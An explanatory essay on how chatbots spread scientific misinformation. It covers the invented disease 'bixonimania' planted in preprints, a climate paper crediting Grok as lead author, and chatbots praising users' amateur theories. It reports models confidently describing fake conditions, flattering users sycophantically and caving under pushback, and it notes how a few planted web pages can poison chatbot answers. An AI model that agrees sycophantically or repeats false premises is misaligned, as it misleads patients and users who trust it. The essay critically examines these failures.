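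These examples do not show how often chatbots gave a false diagnosis. Some came from questions that already used the word "bixonimania". When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The reports name products rather than model versions, so ChatGPT's answer could have changed because of a new model, a different web search or randomness.

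At least some of the answers probably came from web searches, although Osmanovic Thunström presented the experiment as a lesson about training data. The first preprint went online on 26 April, and chatbots were describing the condition the same month. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, while a chatbot connected to a search engine can find a new page within days. The difference matters because taking a page down keeps it out of later searches but does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

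Models are better at rejecting an invented name when it appears nowhere online. In the test by Münch and colleagues, GPT-5 recognised nearly all of the invented bacterial species as fake, but those species had no blog posts or preprints about them. Anyone can get around this by publishing a few pages first. The format of those pages also matters. The American Council on Science and Health cites earlier research in which false claims fooled models more easily in clinical documents than in social media posts.

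A user can also introduce an invented detail by accident, for example by misreading the name of a test. Omar and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai in New York studied this. According to a summary on the claim-checking site Lenz, they gave leading language models fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. In the first round, without extra guidance, the models repeated the false detail and often added to it, confidently explaining conditions that do not exist.

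A model that explains a made-up condition has accepted a false premise, much as GPT-4o did when it named functions for random lists of genes. Giving the model another option can help, as it did for the Claude agents Zhang and Li tested. A doctor could ask a model to list any terms it cannot identify in a case before interpreting the rest.

### How the disease reached a journal

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024. They found that patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens, with an average of 3.1 hours a day for mild cases, 5.3 for moderate ones and 6.6 for severe ones.

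The article concluded that long screen time contributes to dark circles. Its data show only an association, and only 11 patients had severe dark circles. Heavy screen users may also sleep less, and the article lists lack of sleep as a possible cause. Near that conclusion, the article mentions eye strain and then bixonimania, "an emerging form" of dark circles linked to blue light, citing the second preprint. The article thus used a fake disease to help support a causal explanation for a pattern in real patients.

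Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation also made the hoax more convincing, with chatbots giving the condition more weight once a peer-reviewed article had mentioned it. ChatGPT's answer in March 2026 supports this. Its phrase "proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis" is much closer to the wording in *Cureus* than to that of the preprints, which never use "periorbital melanosis" for the condition. The resemblance does not prove that ChatGPT used the article.

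*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, attributes the spread among researchers to their reliance on AI output. A model asked for references on screens and dark circles could have suggested the preprint, but someone in a hurry could also have found it with an ordinary search and cited it without reading it. The journal's notice, *Retraction*, does not specify which happened.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and after *Nature* had contacted the journal. According to the notice, the article contained three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer trust its accuracy or origin. Banchhor and colleagues disagreed with the decision. The false reference gave the editors reason to doubt how carefully the team had prepared the rest of the article, although it does not by itself make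 the measurements of the 250 patients wrong.

The preprint server removed both fake papers. The second had been online for nearly two years when the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026, and the notice, *Withdrawn*, describes the content as fabricated. Frontiers retracted the article with impossible AI-generated diagrams after only three days because readers saw the pictures and complained, whereas few people had reason to open a preprint about a rare eyelid condition.

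### A climate paper with Grok as lead author

The argument in a paper dated March 2025 came from an AI model, according to its byline. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) lists Grok 3 beta, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author ahead of four people. The paper, published in the journal *Science of Climate Change*, rejects the models that attribute global warming to human activity and questions the adjustments scientists make to temperature records.

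Cohler promoted the paper on X as the first peer-reviewed climate paper of its kind, according to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*. Robert Malone, known for spreading misinformation about vaccines, wrote a blog post about it that received more than a million views. Tuoi Tre News (2025) gives the same figure in its version of an AFP report. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* quotes a viral post with the headline "the climate scam is over".

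The labels "peer-reviewed" and "AI" gave the paper authority. Peer review means that a journal's reviewers accepted the paper, but they may not have repeated its analysis. In *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, an AFP report published by the Bangkok Post, researchers in computing and ethics warned against assuming that a paper is neutral because an AI model wrote it. Scientists also disputed some of the paper's references.

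A language model can argue for almost any position a prompt specifies. Novy-Marx and Velikov told Claude which economic framework to use, and it wrote the matching theory. Someone could likewise ask Grok for a paper defending the scientific consensus on climate, so Grok's authorship is not evidence for either conclusion. People also chose to publish the existing Grok paper and put their names on it, and its first page refers readers to a section on what Grok and each person contributed.

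The authors defend their work in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, where they call AFP's article a "baseless, politically motivated attack" and demand an apology. Their reply also lists Grok among those making the demand. Critics can be biased, and a paper is not wrong because AI helped to write it or because it contradicts most scientists. But a public debate would mainly test which side argues better, and a language model can help a side argue well whether or not that side is right.

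Better tests can help identify the cause of warming. If a brighter sun were responsible, the upper atmosphere should warm along with the surface. Greenhouse gases should warm the surface and lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, the layer above, and measurements show this pattern. A paper that proposes a different cause has to explain the stratospheric cooling as well as the surface warming.

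### Private breakthroughs

The Grok paper was at least public, so critics could respond. In private conversations, chatbots have also persuaded users that their ideas are scientific breakthroughs. For example, a user might suggest that gravity is a form of friction. The chatbot calls the idea original, adds equations and technical terms, and proposes applications. The user may have contributed only the first sentence, but now has pages of text that look like physics and that no colleague has checked for mistakes.

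Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, makes this more likely. Researchers at Anthropic first documented it systematically in 2022, in models trained on people's ratings. A sycophantic model may agree with a mistaken user, praise a poor idea or abandon a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?"

Sycophancy makes challenging the model an unreliable way to check a mechanism. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why models assert falsehoods, describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model told a user that it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, the model agreed and apologised. This user was right, but a sycophantic model might give in just as readily to a user who was wrong. It may therefore retract a claimed breakthrough if the user doubts it, or praise it further if the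 user defends it, whether or not the physics is correct.

Praise from a chatbot that praises nearly every theory is weak evidence that a theory is correct, as is approval from an LLM judge that accepts nearly every claim. If one amateur theory in 1,000 were correct, and a chatbot praised 95% of correct theories and 90% of incorrect ones, its praise would raise the chance that a theory is correct from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 950.

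A user can get better evidence by starting a new conversation, presenting the theory as someone else's, and asking for a known observation that contradicts it. The user can then look up the observation instead of relying on the chatbot's opinion. A theory that passes this check still needs expert review and a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Amateurs sometimes have good ideas, and a chatbot can help them express one clearly enough for an expert to assess.

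### Where a hypothesis becomes misinformation

How convincing a claim sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true, for people as well as models. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, an essay that first appeared in The Conversation, describes an event in Cambridge where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers received the most votes for lying. One was an astrophysicist who studies the history of the Milky Way, and an audience member thought that "galaxy archaeology" was "too cool a name to exist". The event was entertainment with only four speakers, not an experiment, but the audience had only the presentations to judge by.

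It is more useful to ask whether the claim is marked as untested, whether its sources exist, whether anyone has tried to refute it, and who will act on it.

GPT-4 wrongly suggested that cimetidine would help disulfiram kill breast cancer cells, but everyone involved knew that this was a hypothesis. Such qualifications are easily lost. The first bixonimania preprint reported a "potential link" with blue light, while Gemini described the condition as "caused by" it. A qualification can also apply to only part of a false claim. The *Cureus* article said that research on the mechanism of bixonimania was under way, which made the mechanism sound uncertain but the disease sound established.

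Checking sources catches invented references, which are a growing problem. In an audit of open-access biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of references they suspected were invented. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Many of the suspect references paired a plausible title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, so a reader has to check that the titles match, not just that the link works. A reference to the bixonimania preprint would have passed even this check, because the preprint existed under the cited title, and a reader would have had to read it to discover the joke.

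An attempt to refute a claim counts only if it could have succeeded. The fake trial reported significant results, but nobody had run it. Peer review may include a serious search for errors, though the *Cureus* article shows that it can miss an obvious one.

A proposed mechanism that is harmless in a laboratory can be dangerous in a chat with a patient. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues defended hallucinated hypotheses on the grounds that laboratory tests would settle them. A person with sore eyes does not run such tests, and may buy special glasses while an allergy or infection goes untreated. In the *Cureus* study, 43% of the patients were willing to pay for treatments for dark circles. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, notes that the patient-safety organisation ECRI named misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026.

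The table applies the four questions to some of these claims. It also includes the leukaemia drug KIRA6 from the tests of Google's Co-Scientist, to show what a hypothesis looks like.

| Claim | Marked as untested? | Sources | Attempts to refute it | Who might act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA6 kills some leukaemia cells by blocking the enzyme IRE1α | Partly. The researchers called for more work on why cells differ | Real research on the drug and enzyme | They tested the effect on cells, but not this mechanism | Researchers choosing the next experiment |
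| Blue light causes bixonimania, as chatbots described it in 2024 | No | Real web pages about an invented disease | None | Patients |
| Humans are not the main cause of global warming, as viral posts about the Grok paper claimed | No | Scientists dispute some of the paper's references | Decades of research contradict it | Voters and politicians |
| A chatbot user has discovered a new law of physics | Often not | Often only the conversation | None, if the chatbot just agrees | The user, family and investors |

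A new idea with no published support or tests can still be a good hypothesis if its author says that it is unsupported and untested, while a claim with real references can be misinformation if those references do not support it. How much checking is reasonable depends on the likely consequences. A biologist can test a doubtful drug on cells in a dish, but a doctor needs much stronger evidence before prescribing it.

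It can be hard to predict who will read a paper. A copy of the Grok paper, for example, is on the Alaska Legislature's website. This shows that a paper can spread beyond readers who know how to evaluate it, though it doesn't show that any legislator relied on it.

Older medical mistakes are harder to classify. Doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide before the trial had some evidence for their reasoning, so many people would call this an honest mistake rather than misinformation. By the four questions, the reasoning should still have come with a warning that it was untested.

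### Does intent matter?

The intent behind a proposed mechanism does not affect whether it is true, and has little effect on the harm it does. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to teach people about language models. She consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible, and filled the preprints with clues that they were fake. Chatbots still gave users the false information, and a journal published it. A patient who received the diagnosis would be just as misinformed as if a company selling blue-light glasses had written the preprints.

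Lying normally means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive, and a chatbot may not intend anything when it repeats such a claim. *The Polite Liar* attributes models' confident falsehoods to training that rewards good style more reliably than truth. It cites a study in which evaluators preferred chatbots' replies to patients over doctors', although the study did not separately assess accuracy. If this explanation is right, developers might fix the problem by changing what they reward, but not by asking whether the model meant to deceive.

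Intent matters more when deciding whom to blame and what to expect next. A researcher who cited the preprint by mistake can correct the article and read sources more carefully, but someone who plants a false mechanism on purpose will adapt to each new check. The next fake disease could have a sensible name, realistic data and several websites that cite one another, with no mention of the Starship Enterprise to reveal that it is fake. Osmanovic Thunström worries that people with malicious aims could use her method, and her small experiment suggests that they would need few resources to do so.

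However, motives are often impossible to establish, and waiting to do so would leave false claims in circulation. The *Cureus* notice gives irrelevant references as the reason, the preprint server's notice gives fabricated content, and neither mentions intent.
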